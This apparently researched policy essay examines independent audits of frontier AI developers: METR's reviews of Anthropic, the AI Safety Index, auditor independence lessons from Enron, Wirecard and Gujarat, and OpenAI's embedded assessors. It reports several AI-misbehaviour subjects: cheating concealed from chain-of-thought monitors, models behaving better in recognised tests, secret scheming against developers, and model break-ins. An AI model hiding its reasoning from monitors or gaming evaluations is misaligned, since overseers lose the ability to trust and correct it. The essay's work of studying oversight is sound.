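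METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training punishes a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it, and anyone who monitors the written reasoning will miss the problem. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

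That is a good result for a limited review, but it depended on Anthropic's honesty. A company that wanted to mislead its reviewers could have repeated its first answer, and the reviewers would have had little way to disprove it. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer model. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, and Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal messaging system. METR could also approach other employees, but it had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That employee's account was not substantially inconsistent with the company's.

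The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), was faster and more critical. It covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and took three weeks, from 11 February to 4 March. Anthropic had supported its claim about the model's limits with a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had at first said this was likely or already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have understood the question better by then, but METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. An auditor with AAL-2 access could have asked the five privately.

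METR again agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but disputed much of the reasoning behind it. It was concerned, for example, that the model might recognise artificial tests and behave better in them. METR also said that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. An auditor would not have evidence from public use before a release, or for a model that the company keeps for its own staff.

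Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions and recommended the earlier one. An appendix to each review sets out the differences, so readers can see which faults Anthropic corrected.

Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication of the 2026 review. It did not use the veto, which METR hopes to remove from future agreements. But if companies can suppress reviews, the published ones will tend to be favourable, and readers should trust them less. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if nothing appeared.

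### Progress since January 2026

These reviews and the agreements that followed are progress, but they do not yet reach AAL-2. In the spring of 2026, METR worked mainly from documents and correspondence. In May, METR (2026) published a review of another Anthropic risk assessment, on the risk that models could automate research and development. Repeated reviews of one developer let METR compare the developer's answers over time, but each review covered a particular risk argument rather than how the company is run.

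The embedded assessors announced in the autumn could provide the longer engagement that AAL-2 requires. OpenAI's arrangement still seems to fall short of AAL-2 because it limits interviews, and further short of AAL-3 because the assessors reportedly could not read internal messages. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers safety practices as well as models, so it may come closer, depending on whether METR can repeat the company's tests and read its decision records. The forecast that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026 now looks a little optimistic, and the forecast of AAL-3 by early 2027 looks much more optimistic.

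### What a clean report is worth

An invented example shows why the level of an audit matters. Of 1,000 developers, 300 have a serious weakness in their governance. An auditor examines all 1,000 and wrongly flags 5% of the 700 sound ones, so 665 sound developers get a clean report. The table compares a weak audit, which detects 40% of the serious weaknesses, with a strong one, which detects 90%.

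| | Weak audit | Strong audit |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed companies that get a clean report | 180 | 30 |
| Sound companies that get a clean report | 665 | 665 |
| Chance that a company with a clean report is flawed | 180/845, about 21% | 30/695, about 4% |

In general, if an audit detects a share *d* of serious weaknesses, the chance that a company with a clean report has one is 0.3(1 − *d*) / [0.3(1 − *d*) + 0.7 × 0.95]. The chance was 30% before the audit, and a clean report from the weak audit lowers it by less than a third. Treating that report as proof of good governance would be an expensive mistake for an insurer.

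The weak audit raises 120 correct alarms and 35 false ones, so about 77% of the companies it criticises are flawed, compared with about 89% for the strong audit. A problem found by a quick, cheap audit can therefore be worth acting on, even though a clean result from one gives little reassurance.

Deception makes clean reports less reliable. Suppose that 100 of the 300 flawed companies are hiding their weakness, and that the strong audit detects 90% of honest weaknesses but only 10% of hidden ones. It then passes 110 flawed companies, 90 of which are hiding their weakness. The chance that a company with a clean report is flawed rises from 4% to about 14% (110/775). For a regulator worried that a company would lie to stay ahead, this is the main argument for paying for AAL-3.

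Nobody knows the detection rates for AI governance audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and having a second team repeat an audit with equivalent access. If the second team found serious weaknesses that the first had missed, the first team's detection rate would be well below 100%. Agreement between the teams would be harder to interpret, because two teams with the same training may miss the same weaknesses.

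### The AI Safety Index

Ratings based on public information are much more common than audits of AI developers. The best known is the AI Safety Index, published about twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, its fourth, seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Their evidence, gathered up to 3 June, came from public documents, press reports, test results and a survey that the institute sent to each company.

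The governance and accountability area has four indicators. One is whether the company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit in an enforceable way. The other three concern whistleblowing: how much of its policy the company publishes, how good the policy is, and whether employees seem able to raise concerns safely in practice.

| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Governance and accountability | Answered the survey |
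|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C− | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | No |

The overall grade is a poor guide to governance because governance counts for only a sixth of it. Z.ai scores just above Alibaba Cloud overall but below it on governance. The governance grade also omits much of what an auditor would examine, such as whether the company has an internal audit unit. The institute considers some of this under safety frameworks, where one indicator covers responsibility for risk and independent oversight. Small differences in score also mean little. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, so it is a C in the index's main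 table and a C+ in the accompanying text.

### What a low grade can mean

A company may get a low grade because it behaves badly. The reviewers marked Meta down on governance partly because, contrary to its fairly good written policy, it had enforced an agreement that stopped a former insider from criticising it.

A low grade may also mean that the company discloses little. The five companies that answered the survey ranked above the four that didn't. Perhaps careful companies are more willing to answer questions. But answering also gives the reviewers more information to credit, and returning the survey is one of the 37 indicators. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers had other reasons to mark xAI down, including weak tests for dangerous capabilities, so it is hard to tell how much not returning the survey lowered its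 rank.

Some companies publish little for legal or cultural reasons. The Future of Life Institute notes that Chinese companies publish few voluntary safety commitments, perhaps partly because their government expects them to follow official rules and draft standards instead. It gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to help them allow for this. Z.ai's F may still reflect what Chinese companies normally publish more than what happens when one of Z.ai's engineers reports a danger.

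Other differences come from the reviewers' judgement. They could weight each indicator as they liked, and not everyone graded every area. Suppose three reviewers give a company a B, a C and an F. The average is (3 + 2 + 0)/3, or about 1.7, which is a C−. Three grades of C− would give the same average. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether the reviewers agreed. The choice of indicators also involves judgement. Companies get credit on one indicator for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, but a company could reject that call and still run its existing models very carefully.

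The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also says that focusing on what it can document may lead it to undervalue safety culture. A company with polished policies could get a good rating even if its employees were frightened, especially if they were too afraid to talk to journalists.

### Whether governance ratings predict anything

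Commercial ratings of corporate governance have a longer history, and their record is discouraging. *Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2010) compared several firms' ratings of American companies with later outcomes such as corrected accounts, shareholder lawsuits, profitability and share returns. The ratings predicted these outcomes much less well than the firms selling them claimed, and ratings from different firms agreed poorly with one another. One firm's ratings had little or no connection even with its own advice to shareholders on how to vote.

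This study is only indirect evidence about AI ratings. The commercial firms rated how well companies served their shareholders, whereas the AI Safety Index grades conduct against safety standards and isn't meant to forecast profits or accidents. Its reviewers also have far more AI expertise than could be built into a general scoring formula. But the commercial ratings also relied on plausible signs of good governance, and had the advantage of thousands of listed companies with standardised accounts. If those signs predicted little even with that advantage, an AI rater needs evidence before claiming that a B means fewer accidents than a D.

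That evidence will be hard to get. With nine companies and very few serious incidents, a statistical test would be almost worthless, and the incidents can mislead. The four developers that disclosed break-ins by their models in the summer of 2026 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, whose companies or AI divisions had just taken the top four places in the index. This doesn't show that good governance causes break-ins, because these developers run some of the most capable models and at least one of them searched its own records for incidents. A less careful developer might have had several without noticing.

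Agreement between raters is also weaker evidence than it looks. SaferAI's researchers and the Future of Life Institute's index both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second on safety frameworks. But the institute took its indicators for that section from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence. The index's reviewers gave their own grades, so the agreement is still some evidence, but less than it would be if the two groups had used separate indicators and evidence.

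### The case for ratings

Ratings remain useful because they are quick and comparable and don't need the company's permission. Seven experts reading prepared files can grade nine companies with a fraction of the time and access needed for nine AAL-2 audits. They judge every company on the same indicators, using evidence with the same closing date, which METR could not do when it reviewed Anthropic alone. The institute also keeps most indicators the same between editions, so readers can follow changes such as xAI's decline. DeepSeek and Mistral received grades even though they ignored the survey, whereas a private auditor would have needed each company's consent to begin work inside it.

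Ratings also show well what companies haven't published. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai has neither a published safety framework nor a clear channel for whistleblowers. It is fair to count this against the company, since publishing a whistleblowing policy takes little effort and employees need to know about it. It would be less fair to penalise a company for not disclosing how it protects its model weights.

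A rating can also give an auditor a starting point. The index's reviewers criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders overrule its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises on the risks of its models. The reviewers could learn about this power from a public document, but an auditor with access to the group's records could find out how often the leaders had used it, what the group had warned them about, and whether those warnings proved right.

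## Who appoints, pays and supervises the auditors

An auditor would need OpenAI's permission to read the records of its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI would also choose the auditor, decide how long they had access, and perhaps decide which parts of their report became public. It is more useful to ask who holds five powers over the audit than to label an auditor independent or not.

Whoever selects the auditor can choose a lenient one, and whoever pays the auditor can stop paying. Whoever sets the scope can exclude the worst problem. If the auditor finds it anyway, whoever controls publication can withhold the finding. If nobody can punish a bad audit, an auditor who overlooks a serious fault has little to lose.

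A company can give up some of these powers and still limit what an audit can find. For example, a developer could let a charity choose and pay the auditor and let the auditor publish its full report, but confine the audit to a model it was about to retire. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information, usually under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

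### Enron and Wirecard

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that it left out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other work. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client.

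Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit, so it was partly checking its own work. In 2001, Enron complained about an Andersen accounting specialist who kept objecting to Enron's methods, and Andersen stopped him from advising on the account. Enron could influence who worked on its audit without a formal right to choose them, because it paid Andersen about a million dollars a week.

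The profession supervised itself at the time, with the big firms reviewing one another. Deloitte & Touche finished a review of Andersen around the time Enron collapsed, and passed the firm. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained, and companies had four big auditors to choose from instead of five. A government that depended on three or four AI evaluators would have good reason to hesitate before closing one.

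Wirecard, a German payments company, admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in bank accounts in the Philippines probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its financial statements for about a decade. The *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee instead of checking directly with a Singapore bank that supposedly held large sums for Wirecard. EY had the right to ask the bank. An auditor can therefore have the right to enough access and still rely on evidence the client supplies.

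Another firm that Wirecard paid helped to expose the fraud. Wirecard's supervisory board, which oversees the managers, hired KPMG in 2019 to examine the allegations against the company. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not confirm whether much of Wirecard's business was real. KPMG had a narrow question to answer, investors were waiting for its report, and it had no earlier approvals of its own to defend. Germany's financial regulator, by contrast, had filed a criminal complaint against *Financial Times* journalists who were investigating Wirecard. In 2023, almost three years after the money had vanished, Germany's audit supervisor fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other firms of public importance.

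### The Sarbanes–Oxley Act

Congress responded to Enron and similar scandals with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The act transferred the power to hire a listed company's auditor from its managers to an audit committee of independent directors. Audit firms may no longer sell their audit clients most kinds of consulting, including internal audit. The partner in charge must hand over the account after five years. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief financial officer within a year of working on its audit, the firm must give up the client.

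The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), on which Brundage and colleagues model their "auditor of auditors". The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, appoints the board's members and approves its budget. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, so a company that dislikes an inspection can't cut the board's income. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years. Its inspectors review individual audits to see whether the auditor had enough evidence, and the board can fine a firm or ban it from auditing listed companies and brokers.

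The Act left one of the five powers largely unchanged, because the company still pays its auditor. Audits also seem to remain uneven. PCAOB inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, since inspectors tend to pick riskier audits and thin evidence does not mean that the accounts were wrong. But these failures occur even in an industry with a century of practice, detailed standards and a full-time supervisor, none of which AI auditing has.

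Audit firms can also compromise the supervisor. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG's American firm obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly through staff it had hired from the board. Some of its partners then reviewed and revised the paperwork for those audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. Politicians can also threaten the supervisor. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the Commission, but the proposal failed in the Senate.

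### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on what happens when companies lose control of their auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. The state required many polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator.

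About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. The engineers found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within a limit.

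Pollution from the plants also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came at the dirtiest plants, whose owners had the most to fear from the regulator. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors as its policy in 2015.

Some audit firms worked in both groups, and the same firm reported more truthfully on plants that hadn't hired it. This suggests that the false reports came mainly from the old system's incentives, and that replacing dishonest auditors would have helped less than changing those incentives.

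A simple calculation shows how those incentives work. A hypothetical auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for four more years. If an honest but harsh report has a 50% chance of ending the contract, it costs the auditor $2 million on average. A false report would cost $10 million in fines and lost business if discovered. With a 5% chance of discovery, the expected cost is $500,000, so lying is more profitable. If a supervisor repeats one audit in four and always detects a false report, the expected cost rises to $2.5 million, which is more than the auditor would lose by being honest. Random assignment removes the cost of honesty, because a developer that cannot choose its auditor cannot drop one for a harsh report.

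The researchers introduced their changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Chimney emissions are also easy to check, because an engineer can take a second reading in the same chimney and compare it with a legal limit. An AI auditor's finding that staff feel free to object to a release is less exact and harder to check. A second team could repeat the interviews, but the staff might have changed their minds or learned what to say. Re-checks would work better for facts on record, such as whether somebody signed a safety statement before the model went live.

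### The White House accord

President Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page accord on 29 September 2026. Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits", which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes in full. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking into other systems. The second is an internal team that checks the controls. The third is an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls are operating as intended. The fourth is an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all the other layers and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

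This arrangement is close to the one in the EU's code of practice. It gives the outside auditor a better task than most AI evaluators have had, because checking whether controls operate means examining the company as well as its models. But the accord's phrase "as intended" means as the company intended. A filter designed to block half of all dangerous requests would pass if it blocked half. An auditor would have to go beyond the accord's wording to ask whether half was enough.

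The National Law Review notes that the signatories did not agree on a definition of independence, qualifications for auditors, testing methods or a duty to publish the results. No agency supervises the companies, and there are no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. The audited companies would therefore choose their auditors and write the criteria.

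Their boards could make up for some of this. If the independent committee hired the auditor, as audit committees must under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, managers would lose an important power without any new law. The accord requires only that the committee receive the auditor's reports. According to Not For Private Gain, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee said in court that the committee had formally requested two delays and that many others had followed its requests for more information. He recalled no pushback. What the committee had learned, and from whom, isn't public. If it depended on reports from the teams whose model it was reviewing, an outside auditor who reported directly to it could be valuable.

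In the accord's last lines, the companies accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This may turn out to be the most important part of the accord, because if Congress codified the steps, it could add the missing rules on independence to a structure that the companies have already said they want.

### Licensing in California and elsewhere

California has gone further, with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, the licensed private bodies that the policy group Fathom proposed. AB 1405 creates the state register of AI auditors. CNBC reports that legislators in Connecticut and Virginia have taken steps towards similar arrangements. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would prefer a federal requirement, but that California could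 help set the rules until there was one.

A licence mainly deals with the fifth power. A government that decides who may audit can also stop a bad auditor from working, which nobody can do under the White House accord. A register is weaker on its own. Customers can use it to check that an auditor exists, and the state can record complaints in it if it chooses to collect them.

Developers can still choose their auditors under a licensing scheme or a register. Fathom describes its proposal as a marketplace, so a developer would presumably choose and pay the licensed organisation it liked best. A strict licensing authority could keep out the worst auditors, but the most lenient of the rest might still win the most work. Gujarat's auditors also had government approval, yet they reported that 7% of plants broke a limit when 59% actually did.

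### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who pledged in September 2026 to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, has also argued for letting them publish their key findings without the company's editorial control, according to a column in Financial Express. Of the five powers, companies are usually most reluctant to give up control over what is published, so the pledge deserves some credit.

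The arrangement is weaker on financial independence. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the Faculty staff's work, and the two companies are also commercial partners. In December 2025 they announced a joint business group to help Accenture's clients use Anthropic's models. An unwelcome finding from Faculty could therefore put far more than the testing fee at risk, and Accenture's clients might be uneasy about a product that its consultants had recommended. Andersen was in a similar position at Enron. Nobody has reported that Faculty has softened its findings. But under a rule like the one in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, Accenture would probably have to choose between testing Anthropic's safeguards and selling its models.

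METR and other nonprofits are discussing using their own money to try out parts of embedded evaluation at Anthropic. Anthropic would not pay them, but they would still need its permission to return. CNBC quotes Anthropic as saying that funding should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. Anthropic justifies paying Accenture directly by citing the urgency of the work.

### OpenAI's four assessors

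Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's pledge by promising outside researchers "employee-level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first four organisations on 16 November. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives most of the detailed terms and quotes OpenAI and the assessors at length.

Apollo Research has the largest task. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI, testing four claims about whether the company's models might secretly work against their developers: that training did not encourage this, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR sets its own priorities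 within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed.

Transluce has six weeks to examine whether OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour are good enough. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this arrangement looks like contract work, which would make Goodfire closer to an adviser than an auditor. The Information reports that Goodfire declined to be bought by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which, if true, shows some independence.

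OpenAI's assessors have much better access for technical questions than most outsiders have ever had. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive source code, training data, partly trained versions of models and records from monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. But OpenAI also holds most of the powers over the assessments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research team and limits whom they may interview. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

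As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo could show that OpenAI's monitors work perfectly without learning whether anyone acts on their alarms. A second assessment, which Transluce and OpenAI hope to begin in early 2027, comes closest to addressing governance because it would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

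OpenAI presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord. If the accord did prompt the programme, a one-page document without penalties led to four agreements in under seven weeks. But the accord may not have been the cause, because Altman had already made a broader promise of his own. thezvi suspects that OpenAI now mentions the accord because it is easier to satisfy than Altman's promise.

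The table compares these arrangements with the two older ones. "Licensed verifiers" refers to Fathom's proposal, which the California laws draw on.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who controls publication | Who can punish a bad audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company accounts since 2002 | Independent directors | The company | Law and auditing standards | The auditor's opinion is public | PCAOB |
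| Gujarat experiment | Random draw | Central pool | The regulator | Reports go to the regulator | The regulator, using re-checks |
| White House accord | The company | Not specified | The company, within a broad aim | No duty to publish | Nobody |
| Licensed verifiers | Probably the developer, from an approved list | Probably the developer | Safety criteria under the licensing law | Depends on the law | The licensing authority |
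| Anthropic's evaluators | Anthropic | Anthropic pays Accenture; nonprofits plan to use their own money | Anthropic and each evaluator | Evaluators, if Amodei's proposal holds | Nobody |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI | OpenAI supplies computing and tools to some | OpenAI and each assessor | Shared, with limits on both sides | Nobody |

A careless evaluator can lose its reputation and its donors, so "nobody" is slightly too strong. But that happens only if outsiders learn that an evaluation was bad, and to find out they would need access to the evidence the evaluator used.

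### Who may publish what

In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it reported outside testers' findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant", which left the company to judge what was relevant. A year later, it was publicly promising outside assessors editorial independence. The Financial Express column questions the value of such promises if a company can delay a finding because it dislikes the wording.

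Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo will publish two reports, which must include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. This is a sensible compromise, and in one respect an improvement on METR's 2026 review of Anthropic, which Anthropic had a general right to veto. Its weakness is that no outsider judges whether a passage OpenAI wants removed is confidential or only embarrassing. The Financial Express column proposes giving that decision to an independent security expert, and publishing the reasons for any cuts along with any serious disagreement.

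Other terms would be much more damaging in a governance audit than in a technical one. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. That makes sense for a claim about computer code, which Apollo can check. But if an engineer tells an assessor that a manager ignored a warning in a private meeting, there may be no other evidence, and OpenAI would have to confirm its own fault. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not what it was. The Baker Panel could report what hundreds of BP workers had told it without naming them or asking BP to agree.

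According to thezvi, Transluce cannot publicly share its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Customers have no other way to learn about those models, and governance matters most when outsiders cannot test the product.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among the seven principles the company issued in September. Security researchers give companies time to fix software faults because an early announcement would help criminals. The argument is far weaker for governance, because criminals gain nothing from learning that a safety committee met too late to stop a release, and customers who are using the model might want to know at once. A fixed deadline would give the company time to prepare its answer without letting it delay the report by taking longer to fix the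 problem.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on employees who will talk to them. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had said wrong and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes he was actually dismissed because he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents'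 reasoning.

Balesni said that in his final call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Wang wrote that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be next. The three sent a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies, urging the company to keep working with outside researchers and to protect open discussion.

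OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They also referred to a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described in their letter. The company said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that it forgave good-faith mistakes, and that it agreed with the letter on monitoring models. It declined to give details because it usually keeps employment matters private.

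*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the *Wall Street Journal* as reporting that the case concerned confidential information allegedly shared with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that. Both sides therefore accept that contact with outsiders was involved, but they disagree about whether the researchers broke a clear rule and whether that was the company's real reason for firing them.

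An independent investigator could probably settle this by reading the policy in force when the researchers shared the information and checking whether OpenAI had disciplined other employees who did the same. OpenAI's account would also be more believable if it opened its investigation before the researchers' public criticism. thezvi reports that most outsiders who discussed the case sided with the researchers, but few of those outsiders can have seen the evidence. OpenAI can't easily defend itself without disclosing more about three former employees. The board's safety committee has the standing to commission such an inquiry and publish a short conclusion.

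When OpenAI announced the four assessors in November, the former researchers argued that the terms made it easy for the company to hide what it wanted. Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week, although Altman had already promised them the same access as an employee. When he asked his colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all, nobody had a good answer.

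A written list, agreed before an assessment starts, could name the subjects that any employee may discuss with an assessor and the few, such as customers' data, that need permission. Cautious employees would then not have to guess which conversations are safe. Employees who followed the list would be protected from dismissal for talking to assessors, and a company that dismissed somebody for leaking could show which rule that person had broken.

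### Working with the company

Auditors benefit from working with a company's staff, though critics of these arrangements sometimes write as if the two should keep well apart. Mother Jones, for example, objects to the word "collaborations" in OpenAI's announcement. An auditor who doesn't know a frontier developer will spend weeks learning where the records are and what they mean. METR found the mistake in Anthropic's account of its training because it could ask follow-up questions and Anthropic's staff went back to check. Auditors also need the company's knowledge to avoid criticizing it unfairly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, but no influence over the conclusions.

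Cooperation also leads to faster repairs. BP corrected the pressure problem at its Whiting refinery as soon as the Baker Panel's consultants reported it, long before the panel published anything. An auditor who kept every finding secret until the final report would look more independent but would leave a danger in place for months.

Cooperation can slowly turn into capture, in which the auditor comes to see things as the company does. Koivula and Tlaie list several ways this can happen without bribery. An assessor may rely on repeat contracts from one developer, or hope for a job there. Some may still own shares in a former employer, because staff of private AI companies often can't sell theirs for years. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the developers they assess, with no uniform rules to correct it.

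Even evaluators that take no fees can feel this pressure. A nonprofit that harshly criticises a developer may lose the next invitation to another evaluator, and its expertise is much less useful without access. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that independence depends on who pays for a report and on what happens to the auditor if it is unfavourable.

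Having several assessors, as OpenAI does, could strengthen or weaken their independence. Four organisations are harder to silence than one, and if three complain about access, the fourth will find it awkward to say that everything was fine. But OpenAI gave each of them different terms, and it can compare their conduct and extend the agreements it finds most comfortable. The assessors could protect themselves by all insisting on the same minimum terms.

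### Pooled funding and assigned auditors

Developers could pay into a common fund that hires the auditors. The sums would be small for the developers. If an AAL-2 audit costs $3 million, three times the minimum that Brundage and colleagues estimate, auditing the nine companies in the AI Safety Index would cost $27 million a year. If the levy were proportional to revenue, smaller companies would pay less.

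Who runs the fund matters more than its size. If the developers' own association ran it, they could cut the budget after a year in which auditors reported serious problems. The PCAOB avoids this because its fee is compulsory and a public agency approves its budget. A voluntary fund could get some of this protection by collecting several years of contributions in advance.

Insurers are another source of pressure. Koivula and Tlaie recall that after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, the beginning of what became the TÜV inspection bodies. An insurer has reason to want thorough inspections because it pays when a boiler explodes. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Miles Brundage suggests that insurers and large business customers could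 demand audits before any government does. They would care most about losses they might have to bear, such as an interrupted service. An insurer is liable only up to the policy limit, so it has less reason to pay for an audit of dangers too large for any policy to cover.

Assigning auditors at random would be harder than it was in Gujarat, because only a few organisations are qualified and each has dealings with several developers. A random draw might send Accenture to Anthropic or a researcher to a recent employer. A public body could instead assign auditors after excluding those with declared conflicts, and let the developer object only by naming another conflict. It could also rotate the auditors every few years. A new team would have no earlier approval to defend, as KPMG had none at Wirecard, but it would need time to learn how the company worked.

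### Cooling-off periods and a supervisor

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move from a developer to an auditor or back. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors also include cooling-off periods, along with conflict disclosures. Many of the people who understand frontier training have worked for a developer, and if they had to wait three years before auditing, much of what they knew would be out of date. It seems reasonable to let them join sooner, provided that they sell their shares and don't examine their former employer. The wait before moving from an auditor to a developer should be stricter, because an assessor who hopes to be hired by a developer soon has a reason to judge it leniently.

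The people who propose these rules also have ties to AI companies. Brundage worked at OpenAI for seven years, and his institute, AVERI, has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies. He describes the donors as insiders who want more accountability, and they may well be. AVERI promotes audits, so the donations matter less than they would if it carried them out, but they would matter a great deal if it became the "auditor of auditors".

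Such a supervisor would need the right to see whatever the auditor saw, because nobody can judge an audit from the report alone. Each year it could pick a few finished audits at random and repeat part of the work, much as the engineers did in Gujarat. If an auditor had reported that the head of safety signed off every release on time, the supervisor would recheck the signatures and choose for itself which engineers to interview. Licensing a few more auditors than the developers need would make the supervisor's threat to ban an auditor more credible, because another could take over the work.

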